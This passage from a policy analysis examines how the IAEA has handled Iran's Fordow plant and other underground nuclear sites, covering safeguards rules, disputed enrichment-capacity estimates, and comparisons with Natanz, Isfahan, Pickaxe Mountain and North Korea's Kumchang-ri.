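He took a stricter view of Arak. Iran had given the IAEA design information for that reactor but was refusing to let inspectors check it, arguing that a visit so early in construction was unjustified. This refusal, the adviser said, was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. In his analysis, then, keeping inspectors out of a known site broke the main agreement, while telling them late about a new site broke only the arrangements under it. (Iran began letting inspectors back into Arak in August 2009.)

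The adviser also said that "non-compliance" has no special definition in the statute and does not oblige the board to do anything. The board has to judge whether a state's conduct means the IAEA can no longer verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. That would have been hard to show from Fordow in 2009, because no uranium had entered the plant and ElBaradei reported that the agency was still verifying that Iran had not diverted its declared material. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2008), Iran went further and treated non-compliance as meaning diversion to military use.

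Ford (2009), a former American non-proliferation official, rejects this reading of the statute in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*. He calls the phrase "inconsistent with its obligations" a bureaucrat's way of saying that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations. He argues that non-compliance is a technical fact for inspectors to report, and that the word "shall" then requires the board to tell the Security Council. He predicted that the board would not do so. A week later the board did ask ElBaradei to send its resolution to the Council, so the Council heard about Fordow, but without a formal finding of non-compliance.

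The board's later practice fits the adviser's account better than Ford's. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at locations other than Fordow. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes reporting such a finding as mandatory, yet says that the board "deferred" the report to give Iran time. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) describes this as Iran's first referral for non-compliance in 20 years, which does not count the 2009 Fordow resolution.

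### The rule since 2009

In June 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 gave Modified Code 3.1 a second legal basis by requiring Iran to apply it, regardless of how Article 39 should be read. The resolution could not settle what Iran's obligations to the IAEA had been between 2007 and 2009, and Iran regarded the Council's resolutions as illegal.

Iran resumed applying the rule under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. It stopped on 23 February 2021, when it ended its commitments under that deal (IAEA, 2025). Iran saw the rule as one of its concessions in a bargain that had failed. The IAEA says the obligation dates from 2003 and did not depend on the deal.

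The Darkhovin problem has recurred as a result. In June 2023 Iran's nuclear agency said on its website that the country had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor, and that November a vice-president said excavation for another reactor would start within days. The IAEA received no early design information for any of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), submitted in June, says that this significantly obstructs the agency's ability to check the plants' design. It also describes Iran, as the agency did in 2009, as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified rule.

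The board returned to the subject on 10 June 2026, passing a resolution by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions. In the text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), the board stressed Iran's legal obligation to apply the rule and cited resolution 1929, which had lapsed under the 2015 deal but which the board treated as in force again. By then the dispute went well beyond Code 3.1. In July 2025, after the attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran had passed a law suspending all cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied, much as it had in 2007, that Iran could not suspend the agreement by itself.

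## The Western and Israeli case: size, secrecy and depth together show purpose

The IAEA found only that Iran had reported Fordow late, but the United States, Britain and France drew a conclusion about the plant's purpose. On 25 September 2009, at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh, President Barack Obama, alongside French President Nicolas Sarkozy and British Prime Minister Gordon Brown, announced that Iran had spent several years building a covert enrichment plant near Qom. In the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Obama accepted that Iran had a right to peaceful nuclear power, but said the plant's "size and configuration" was inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Sarkozy threatened sanctions if Iran had not changed course by December.

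Unnamed American officials explained the reasoning within the hour in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). They said Iran could not easily make weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, because inspectors would notice, and if Iran expelled the inspectors everyone would assume the worst. So a government that wanted the option of a bomb would build a second plant in secret. Western intelligence services had spent several years looking for one. The plant they found was disguised, heavily protected and too small for reactor fuel, but the right size for "a bomb or two a year".

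The officials said Iran wanted to be able to make weapons-grade uranium without other countries knowing. They did not claim that it had decided to build a bomb. Their claim is easier to defend than the claim that a bomb programme was under way, and it is the one worth testing.

### What the three governments knew

The officials said they had known about the site for several years and that Obama first heard of it as president-elect. In the summer of 2009, once they were confident it was an enrichment plant, the three governments' intelligence services began preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA, to be ready by the third week of September. Talks with Iran were due on 1 October. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes an official as saying the allies meant to disclose the site "early in any dialogue process".

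Iran's letter of 21 September arrived first. The IAEA told the three governments about it, and they briefed the agency on 24 September and went public the next day. They said they moved quickly because the letter contained almost no detail and the IAEA needed more to investigate. (Until then, they had not told the IAEA about the plant either.)

The officials also said that Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. They claimed to have known this before the letter arrived, but would not say how Iran had found out. In the U.S. government's prepared *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, however, the answer to why Iran revealed the plant at that moment, marked as drafted by the intelligence agencies, is "We do not know." The government's talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, say that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter. Iran's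 timing fits the officials' explanation, but the U.S. government never published evidence for it.

The same documents express different degrees of confidence about Fordow's purpose. Obama called the plant inconsistent with a peaceful programme, while the talking points say it "may be well-suited for a military purpose". The intelligence agencies' answers say that Iran could use it for centrifuge research or for weapons-grade uranium. They also say that the civilian AEOI, not the military, was responsible for the plant, and that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Obama's claim about the plant's purpose went further than the agencies' description of what Iran could do with it.

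### Too small for a reactor

The American government compared Fordow with Natanz, which Iran had designed for 54,000 centrifuges to fuel the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On that scale, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would provide about one-eighteenth of the plant's fuel.

Even that was generous to Iran. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists, used IAEA measurements at Natanz to estimate that Iran's first-generation centrifuges each achieved 0.44 separative work units a year. At that rate, they wrote in Nuclear Engineering International, Fordow would take close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for a large reactor. The comparison with Natanz works only if each centrifuge produces about 2 units a year, more than four times as much.

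Iran's description of Fordow as a pilot plant doesn't fit well either. Crail points out that Iran already had a pilot plant at Natanz, designed for about 1,000 centrifuges, and did not appear to be preparing Fordow for the small test cascades used at Natanz. But Salehi said in October 2009 that he hoped to install newer centrifuges at Fordow.

But a plant that can't fuel a reactor isn't necessarily a weapons plant. Natanz, as it was running in November 2009, couldn't fuel a reactor either, so a backup for Natanz couldn't be expected to. Barzashka and Oelrich also warn against treating an uneconomic plant as a military one. Iran could have bought enrichment more cheaply abroad, but it had decided that foreign suppliers were unreliable and was willing to pay for independence. A government that thinks this way might also pay extra to protect part of its capacity from bombs.

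### How long Fordow would have needed for a bomb

Independent analysts disagreed about whether Fordow was the right size for weapons. Barzashka and Oelrich thought it was too small for that as well, but David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security disputed this in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* (2009). Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) gives results for several levels of performance. The American government did not state its assumptions, but the other estimates below are for 3,000 first-generation centrifuges starting from natural uranium.

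| Estimate | Assumed output per centrifuge (separative work units a year) | Time to make enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Barzashka and Oelrich | 0.44 | More than 3.4 years |
| Iran Watch, at the rate then achieved at Natanz | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Albright and Brannan | 0.6 to 1.5 | Roughly 1 year |
| Iran Watch, at the centrifuge's estimated capacity | 2 | 6 months |
| White House | Not stated | 6 months to 1 year |

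Barzashka and Oelrich assume centrifuges only slightly slower than those in Iran Watch's lower case. Their results differ mostly because Iran Watch assumes a bomb needs about a third less uranium than the IAEA's planning figure, which Barzashka and Oelrich use. In *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka defends the larger amount. She argues that a bomb with less uranium would need a more sophisticated design, and that the extra time Iran spent developing it would cancel out the time saved in production.

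The argument with Albright and Brannan is mainly about how well the centrifuges worked. They thought many of the machines the IAEA counted as running at Natanz were idle or broken, so the working ones must have performed better than the average for all the machines counted. They noted that between June and October 2009 Natanz's daily output held steady while the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,920 to 3,936.

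Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, answered that the steady output figures came from Iranian operators' logbooks, which tended to overstate production. The independently calibrated measurements showed output per machine rising only from 0.43 to 0.49. Their argument about Natanz is stronger than their critics' because it relies on measurements that Iran did not control.

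It is less clear that Natanz was a good guide to Fordow. Albright and Brannan (2009) object in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* that using Natanz to predict Fordow's performance ignores what Iran had learned from running its first plant. Barzashka and Oelrich accept that a sudden leap in performance at Fordow would prove their forecast wrong, but they saw no evidence that one was coming.

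Judging Iran's purpose, though, requires knowing what output its planners expected when they chose the plant's size. Barzashka argues that they would have planned around actual performance, not what they hoped for. But Iran says it chose the site in 2007, and her measurements begin in November 2008. If the planners expected 2 units a year from each centrifuge, they would have expected Fordow to be capable of almost two bombs a year, however badly the machines later performed. The low estimate is therefore better evidence of what Fordow could do in 2009 than of what Iran wanted from it.

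Even the low estimate leaves grounds for suspicion. Barzashka and Oelrich reasoned that if Fordow was too small for either fuel or weapons, it made most sense as one of several similar plants. Iran had told the IAEA it had no others under construction or in operation, but within days of their article it announced plans for ten more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* says that the timing of Fordow's construction and announcement didn't prove an intention to deceive, but that it was "getting harder and harder" to give Iran the benefit of the doubt.

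Barzashka and Oelrich make another point that weakens the argument from size, whichever estimate is right. Other countries threatened Natanz because Iran could use it to make a bomb, not because it made reactor fuel. A backup would make bombing Natanz pointless only if it preserved that ability. So a plant meant only to deter an attack could be the same size as one meant for weapons.

Size, secrecy and depth aren't independent evidence of purpose, because fear of an air raid could lead a government to build a small plant, put it in a tunnel and keep quiet about it. That fear explains the depth easily and the size fairly well. It explains two years of silence towards the IAEA less well, because Iran never asked to give confidential notice. Secrecy is therefore the strongest part of the case that the Western governments made in 2009, and depth adds little evidence of purpose.

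### The archive and the Al Ghadir project

Stronger evidence about Fordow's origin appeared in 2018. Early that year, Israeli agents removed documents on Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them publicly in April. Kindler's *Risky Business* reports that the agents took about 20% of the archive and believed they had a representative sample. The Arms Control Association reports that Israel shared the material with several other governments.

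In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (2019), Albright, Pabian and Stricker analysed the documents about Fordow. They say the site began as "Al Ghadir", part of the Amad Plan, an early-2000s programme to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published a summary as *Summary of Report* (2019).

Their evidence for the location is a photograph of the project's support buildings, which they matched to satellite images of Fordow and dated to 2004 or earlier. Tunnel diagrams from the archive also match the entrances at the site. Their evidence for the purpose comes from documents that describe a plant to turn low-enriched uranium into weapons-grade uranium, enough for at least one or two bombs a year. One document is a draft order transferring responsibility for this work from the AEOI to the defence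 ministry.

If the documents are genuine, Iran misled the IAEA in December 2009 when it described the location as a general area for shelters. The documents also make the dispute about centrifuge performance less important. The Al Ghadir plant was to start with uranium that another plant had already enriched. With that material, even centrifuges as slow as Barzashka and Oelrich estimated would produce enough for a bomb in about a year. They thought Iran was unlikely to try this in 2009, because inspectors at Natanz would notice the missing uranium. But Iran had not yet declared Natanz when it drew up the Amad Plan.

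The archive does not show what happened to Fordow between 2003, when Iran reorganised the Amad Plan, and Iran's announcement of the plant. American intelligence judged in 2009 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, so Iran's civilian agency could have taken over a half-finished military plant for a different use.

Albright and colleagues fill the gap with accounts from IAEA inspectors. By these accounts, on the first visit in October 2009, Iranian workers were stripping the pipes out of one of the two centrifuge areas and cutting away more rock. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed room for larger equipment. Several inspectors suspected that Iran had designed this area to produce weapons-grade uranium and was hurriedly converting it. In its report that November, the IAEA said only that the plant matched Iran's design information. The FDD summary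 includes the caveat that some evidence contradicts the inspectors' suspicion and that not everyone accepts it. The suspicion is worth taking seriously, but it became public only ten years later and without the inspectors' names.

Iran denies all of it. In May 2018 a foreign ministry spokesman called the archive a "ridiculous propaganda" stunt, according to The National. The Iran Primer quotes Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, as saying that Netanyahu's claims were wrong and that the IAEA had dismissed such allegations in 2015. In August 2025 the head of the AEOI still called the case against Iran a "fabricated and fake dossier", according to Iran International's *Iran nuclear dispute entirely based on fabricated Israeli data, official says* (2025).

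Israel took these documents from Iran and chose which ones to release, so they call for caution. But these denials don't explain the tunnel diagrams or the photograph, and the IAEA could not have assessed the archive in 2015 because Israel only obtained it in 2018. The evidence is fairly strong that Fordow began as a weapons project, but much weaker that it was still one in 2009.

### Why declaring the plant did not end the objection

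Once Iran had declared Fordow and inspectors were visiting it, the argument from secrecy lost most of its force. The Western governments and Israel kept objecting anyway, for a reason that doesn't depend on what Iran intended. It can be set out in steps:

1. Inspectors can report that a state is making weapons-grade uranium, but they can't stop it.
2. A state with enough centrifuges and a stock of partly enriched uranium could finish the work in months or less.
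3. Sanctions and diplomacy usually take longer than that.
4. Other states could act in time only by destroying the plant.
5. If they can't destroy it, the inspectors' warning comes too late to help.

Albright and Brannan made part of this argument in November 2009. They thought an air attack would probably destroy Natanz but that a plant deep inside a mountain would withstand one, although bombers could hit its tunnel entrances. Barzashka and Oelrich, who disagreed with them on much else, also saw a danger that Iran might expel the inspectors and then enrich uranium in hardened plants.

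In late 2011 and 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", where its nuclear programme would be too well protected and dispersed for an attack to stop it. Iran could reach that point without deciding to build a bomb or breaking any inspection rule. On this view, how long Israel had to act depended on how quickly Iran moved its enrichment underground, even if Iran was still some way from a weapon.

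Events at Fordow gave the warning some support. Iran began enriching uranium there to nearly 20% in December 2011, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons-grade. The Critical Threats Project (2016), an American research group, reports that a growing share of this uranium came from Fordow instead of the more vulnerable Natanz, and that 1,076 additional centrifuges had more than doubled Fordow's capacity.

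Step 4 is the most disputable part of the argument, because whether a plant can be destroyed depends on who is attacking it. The United States had heavier bombs than Israel, so a plant that was safe from Israeli aircraft might not be safe from American ones. Barak's deadline applied to Israel acting alone. Step 3 is also less certain than it looks. Even if nobody can stop a government from making a bomb in the first month, it may hold back because it fears what would follow over several years.

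American officials made a simpler argument in public. In December 2013 Obama told a forum in Washington that Iran did not need an underground, fortified plant like Fordow to have a peaceful nuclear programme. His argument holds only if nobody would bomb a peaceful programme. Iran's case for the plant was that somebody might, and Israel and the United States did attack Fordow in 2025 while it was still under inspection. Fortification shows that a government expects an attack, and a government with a civilian programme can reasonably expect one if its enemies don't believe the programme is civilian.

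### The limits in the 2015 deal

The 2015 nuclear deal put this objection into practice by restricting Fordow more tightly than Natanz. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium at Fordow, research enrichment there or keep nuclear material on the site. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges in one wing, some to make stable isotopes for medicine and industry and the rest idle. The site would become a centre for nuclear physics and technology. At Natanz, Iran could go on enriching uranium to 3.67% with up to 5,060 centrifuges for the first ten years.

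Fordow and Natanz were both declared, open to inspectors and run by the same civilian agency. Fordow's history of secrecy may have counted against it, but Natanz had also begun as a secret plant. The most obvious remaining difference is that Fordow was much harder to destroy. The negotiators let Iran keep this protected site on condition that it did nothing there that would make the protection dangerous. They did not treat the depth of the tunnels as a violation.

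Critics thought this left Iran with too much. The FDD summary criticizes American negotiators for failing to get Fordow closed, although it had "no credible civilian nuclear justification", and warns that Iran could resume enrichment there fairly quickly. Iran did so in November 2019, and was enriching to 20% at Fordow by January 2021. The restart shows that limits on what happens inside a hardened site last only as long as the agreement that sets them, whereas the tunnels remain afterward. But Iran restarted only after the United States had left the deal in 2018, so this isn't evidence that it would have broken the limits if the deal had lasted.

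Closing or destroying Fordow would not have removed the danger of a secret plant. The Washington Institute's *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant*, published during the Israeli attacks of June 2025, calls eliminating Fordow necessary but not sufficient, because Iran might use suspected secret sites to produce weapons.

### Whether safeguards can rest on a threat of force

Iran's defenders can reply that safeguards can't lawfully rely on the threat of bombing. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, and Iran's safeguards agreement doesn't require Iran to keep its plants vulnerable to attack. On this view, other states have no valid complaint about Fordow's depth, because it only prevents an illegal attack.

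This argument is legally sound, but it doesn't fully answer the strategic objection. The Security Council can lawfully authorise force against a state that is building a bomb, and a hardened plant would resist that attack too. Other states may also bargain for limits on a buried plant without claiming that burial is illegal, as they did in 2015.

The reply is strongest against Barak's zone of immunity argument, which gave Israel a reason to attack before Iran finished protecting its plants, whether or not Iran had decided to build a bomb. A government that hears this argument has reason to dig faster and to say less about where. Barzashka and Oelrich advised Iran that opening its programme further to the IAEA would do more to prevent an attack than burying it. That advice works only if the states making the threats are willing to be reassured by inspection, and Barak's argument implies that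 inspection alone would not be enough.

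## How the IAEA has treated other underground sites

Fordow alone can't show whether the IAEA objects to a plant being underground. The agency faulted Iran for late notice and not for building inside a mountain, but the late notice was already sufficient grounds for complaint. Iran has put nuclear work underground at several other sites, which differ in what Iran declared, when it declared it and whether inspectors got in. If the IAEA objected to depth itself, it should have objected to all of these sites in much the same way.

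### Natanz, 2002–2003

The main enrichment plant at Natanz was also once an undeclared underground site. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that later named the tunnels near Qom, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei asked Iran about Natanz the next month and visited in February 2003. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, Iran first declared two enrichment plants at Natanz during that visit. They were a pilot plant above ground for about 1,000 centrifuges and a plant for more than 50,000 that Iran was building underground.

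At that point only the original Code 3.1, with its 180-day deadline, bound Iran. Iran told the IAEA that the large plant would start receiving centrifuges in early 2005, so notice was not due before mid-2004, and Iran did not breach the rule by building the halls unannounced.

It is less clear whether Iran gave late notice of the pilot plant. Iran planned to put uranium into its first centrifuges there in June 2003, so notice was due in December 2002, about two months before ElBaradei's visit. But the word "normally" in the rule allowed some leeway, and the IAEA did not list the pilot plant among Iran's failures in its June report. Even if the notice was late, it was for the plant on the surface.

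The failures that the IAEA did list concerned uranium. Iran had not reported importing about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, or what it did with the material afterwards. By November 2003 the agency had added experiments in which Iran enriched small amounts of uranium with centrifuges and lasers, and others in which it separated a little plutonium.

The centrifuge tests took place above ground, in a Tehran workshop owned by the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran first said the workshop had made centrifuge parts and had never used uranium. It did not let inspectors take samples until August 2003, and by then it had altered the building considerably. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride there in 1999 and 2002, using material that included 1.9 kilograms it had earlier said had leaked from its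 containers.

In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over the breaches listed in the November 2003 report. That list included a workshop in central Tehran but not the country's largest underground enrichment plant.

This is partly because the old rule did not yet cover empty halls. But when the IAEA closed that gap by getting Iran to accept the modified rule, it did not ask for anything that applied only to underground plants.

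### The Isfahan tunnels

Iran later stored some of its most sensitive material in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued in February, says the tunnels held uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 20% and 60%. The material belonged to four declared plants, one that converts uranium and three that make reactor fuel or the powder for it.

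The tunnel complex is not listed separately among Iran's 22 declared facilities. The IAEA treats the relevant stretches of tunnel as parts of those four plants, so its inspectors claim the same rights there as in the plants' other buildings. This arrangement evidently worked well enough for accounting while inspectors had access. By June 2025, they had verified all but eight kilograms of Iran's estimated stock of uranium enriched to 60% across all of its sites.

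IAEA inspectors have not seen any of the stock in the tunnels since the attacks. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. It asked to check the design of the four plants' sections and count the material in them. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked and that nobody could expect normal safeguards in the circumstances.

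Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in April that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, according to Arab News' *Iran’s highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026). The IAEA normally aims to detect within one month if a state diverts roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium, but by the February report, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for more than eight months.

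In that report, the agency does not fault Iran for keeping near-weapons-grade uranium in a tunnel. It complains that it can no longer get in to count such material, as it did before under the same rock.

### The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran notified the agency of a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP). Iranian officials publicly presented a new enrichment site as their response to the vote. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned their first visit for 13 June, but the agency cancelled it because Israel began bombing that day.

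No inspector has seen the plant since. By November 2025 the IAEA had classified 13 of Iran's other declared facilities as unaffected by the attacks and eight as affected. It could not put IFEP in either group. In February 2026 Iran said that IFEP had also been attacked, but did not say whether it had contained uranium. The agency could not verify that the plant had been attacked because it did not know exactly where it was.

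In a letter of 18 February, the IAEA then offered to start by examining the plant's design information, either at the site or elsewhere, such as the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran. A first meeting would therefore not have required Iran to take anyone into the tunnel. The agency hoped to visit the plant immediately afterwards, partly to confirm that it had been attacked.

By November Iran had neither shown the IAEA the design plans nor let it visit the plant. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story about a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, reports that the agency did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material". The agency said it was "increasingly concerned", but it had already called the lack of access "a matter of increasing concern" in February, so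 the November wording was less of an escalation than the headlines suggested.

#### How little the declaration tells an inspector

At Fordow, the first inspection took place 35 days after Iran's letter. At IFEP, the process had still not got past the first letter when the IAEA issued its November report, 519 days after the site was declared.

Inspectors need a site's location to visit it, and satellite analysts need it to know which tunnel entrance to watch. The IAEA also needs the site's layout and an opening inventory to plan inspections and start accounting for its nuclear material.

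A government can declare a site and still hide what inspectors most need to know about it. Iran has told the IAEA that an enrichment plant exists and roughly what it is for. A government that wanted to use such a plant secretly could disclose that much without making secret use much harder.

The declaration is still worth something. The agency can ask for access to IFEP by name, and its board can judge Iran's refusals, whereas it would first have to discover an undeclared plant. By declaring IFEP, Iran also exposed itself to the charge of keeping inspectors out of a known site, which the agency's legal adviser had treated in 2009 as more serious than late notice. (Iran's answer is that American threats to attack make inspections impossible.)

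The IAEA has been slower to accuse Iran of reporting IFEP late. In the passages on Modified Code 3.1 in its February and June reports, the agency complains about reactors that Iran announced publicly, but it doesn't mention IFEP. It may lack the facts to make the accusation, since its reports give no date for Iran's decision to build the plant or for the first uranium.

#### Is the plant underground?

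IFEP may well be inside the Isfahan tunnel network, as diplomats told Reuters they believe, but a senior diplomat also told Reuters that its location was still unknown. LBC's *Nuclear watchdog 'increasingly concerned' about underground Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) treats the underground location as settled in its headline. The IAEA's complaint would be the same if the plant were above ground.

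At the time of the February report, Iran was keeping inspectors out of all four of its declared enrichment plants, including Fordow, which is inside a mountain, and the buried halls at Natanz. The IAEA singled out IFEP for extra concern, saying that inspectors had never been there. For Fordow, inspectors have drawings, more than fifteen years of visits and a last known inventory. If depth had been its main worry, the agency would probably have singled out Fordow.

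### Pickaxe Mountain

The IAEA has nearly the opposite problem at Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La. This tunnel complex is publicly known to lie about two kilometres south of Natanz, but Iran has not declared it as a nuclear facility.

In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked an above-ground centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz, Salehi announced that Iran was building an underground replacement nearby. According to Berman (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog chief says construction observed at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, Grossi later recalled the Iranians saying that they would "put everything in tunnels, inside a mountain" to protect it from attack. Iran had given the same reason for building Fordow, but not when construction there began.

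Iran has not explained how it will use the tunnels. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to the site. The only information the agency has received about the site's purpose is a 2021 statement that Iran intended to carry out nuclear activities there.

Whether Iran has to say more depends on what it plans to do inside the mountain, which it won't disclose. A workshop that only assembles centrifuges contains no uranium, so it isn't a nuclear facility under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Additional Protocol does require states to report where they assemble centrifuges, but Iran no longer applies it. If Iran has decided to enrich uranium there, Modified Code 3.1 required it to tell the IAEA as soon as it made that decision. Iran's silence could therefore be lawful or a breach,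 and nobody can tell which by looking at the entrances.

The IAEA has repeatedly asked Iran about the tunnels. In April 2025 Grossi told reporters that Iran's reply was "it's none of your business" (Tandon, 2025, *UN watchdog asks Iran to clarify tunnels but upbeat on deal*). He said he couldn't rule out Iran storing undeclared material there, though he didn't want to speculate. He objected to Iran's claim that it need not tell the agency about planned facilities in advance, a position he called unique in the world. He also asked about an older tunnel complex nearby, which dates from 2007. Iran has never given a reason for that complex either, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

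Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images couldn't show what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should come and see. He was right about the images, but his government had not let the inspectors in. By late 2026 Tehran was saying that no nuclear activity was taking place there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). This fits the 2021 statement if the planned work has not begun.

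#### The state of the site in late 2026

The images do show extensive construction. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, judged that construction was in its late stages in September 2025. In September 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, which combines six years of satellite radar with photographs from July and August. The analysts found more road activity in 2026 than in any earlier year. Workers had laid concrete on roads and around the tunnel entrances and were clearing away excavated rock, which suggests that they had moved from digging to fitting out the inside.

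Israeli intelligence concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the June 2025 war. The CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor refute this. They doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because builders were still at work, security inside the perimeter had not increased, and the only vehicles and equipment they could see were for construction.

Construction also continued after 17 June 2026, when Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to keep its nuclear programme as it was. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether the site is part of the nuclear programme, which Iran hasn't clarified.

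Reports of later images suggest a quieter site. Iran had already blocked the two eastern entrances with soil by 22 April, according to Ynet's *Satellite images reveal suspicious activity at secret Iranian site*. *The Mountain May Be Empty. The Uranium Is Missing*, from the newsletter transitionprotocol, reports that the Institute for Science and International Security called the site "dormant" based on an image from 7 October. This account is second-hand, and the newsletter also makes unsupported claims, but it is consistent with President Donald Trump's statement on 26 November that the United States had seen no real activity at Pickaxe Mountain, which he named as the first target if American strikes resumed. The blocked entrances could mean that Iran has sealed something inside or that it has left the tunnels empty.

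Trump threatens Pickaxe Mountain more often than any other underground site, but the IAEA does not mention it in its reports of February or June 2026. Both reports mention IFEP repeatedly. The agency has a declaration to enforce at IFEP, whereas it has only questions about Pickaxe Mountain and is legally entitled to answers only if Iran is carrying out, or has decided to carry out, certain activities inside.

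### Kumchang-ri, North Korea

Digging alone set off the dispute at Kumchang-ri. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had detected thousands of workers tunnelling into a mountain there, about 40 kilometres from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. The agencies suspected a hidden reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have wrecked the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

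The IAEA had inspectors in North Korea, but their job was to monitor the freeze at Yongbyon. The agency had sought wider access in 1993, when it requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This time the United States negotiated access for itself. North Korea at first wanted $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit American teams, and the United States promised food aid and help growing potatoes but denied that this was payment for the inspection.

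The first team visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished, almost bare network of tunnels. The State Department reported that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, either complete or under construction. The tunnels were also the wrong size and shape for a reactor of the kind North Korea had built at Yongbyon. The department did not rule out that North Korea had intended another nuclear use for the site. A second team found no significant change in May 2000.

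North Korea had nine months to remove equipment between the newspaper report and the first visit. Changing the dimensions of the tunnels would have been harder, so the conclusion about the reactor is fairly secure.

North Korea did later build an enrichment plant without the outside world noticing, but that plant was above ground. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall in a former fuel-fabrication building at Yongbyon and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges. Yongbyon was among the most closely photographed sites in the country, but the IAEA's inspectors had left in April 2009, and photographs of the roof did not reveal what was inside.

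### The cases compared

The table also includes Fordow and two surface sites, because underground sites alone can't show whether being underground made a difference. "Located" means the inspecting side knew where the site was.

| Site | Underground | Declared | Located | Inspected | How treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz halls | Yes | February 2003, after exposure | Yes | From February 2003 | No breach for building them unannounced |
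| Kalaye Electric workshop, Tehran | No | Uranium tests admitted only in October 2003 | Yes | Samples taken in August 2003 | Breach, for unreported uranium |
| Fordow | Yes | September 2009 | Yes | October 2009 to June 2025 | Faulted for late notice |
| Darkhovin reactor (2009) | None reported | Design information in September 2009, after a request in 2007 | Yes | Not yet under construction | Faulted for late notice, in almost the same words |
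| Isfahan tunnels | Yes | Yes, as parts of four declared plants | Yes | Not since June 2025 | Urgent requests for access since the attacks |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | Probably | 12 June 2025 | No | Never | "Increasing concern" |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Yes | No, though announced publicly | Yes | Never | Questions about its purpose |
| Kumchang-ri | Yes | No | Yes | By American teams, 1999 and 2000 | No violation found by the United States |

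The IAEA has treated underground sites in very different ways, and it has treated surface sites just as severely. It has complained about unreported uranium, late notice and lack of access, but in none of these cases did it object to a site's depth. The declaration column is a poor guide by itself, because Iran has declared the plant that worries the agency most. Inspectors have never seen that plant and don't know where it is, which sets it apart from the others.

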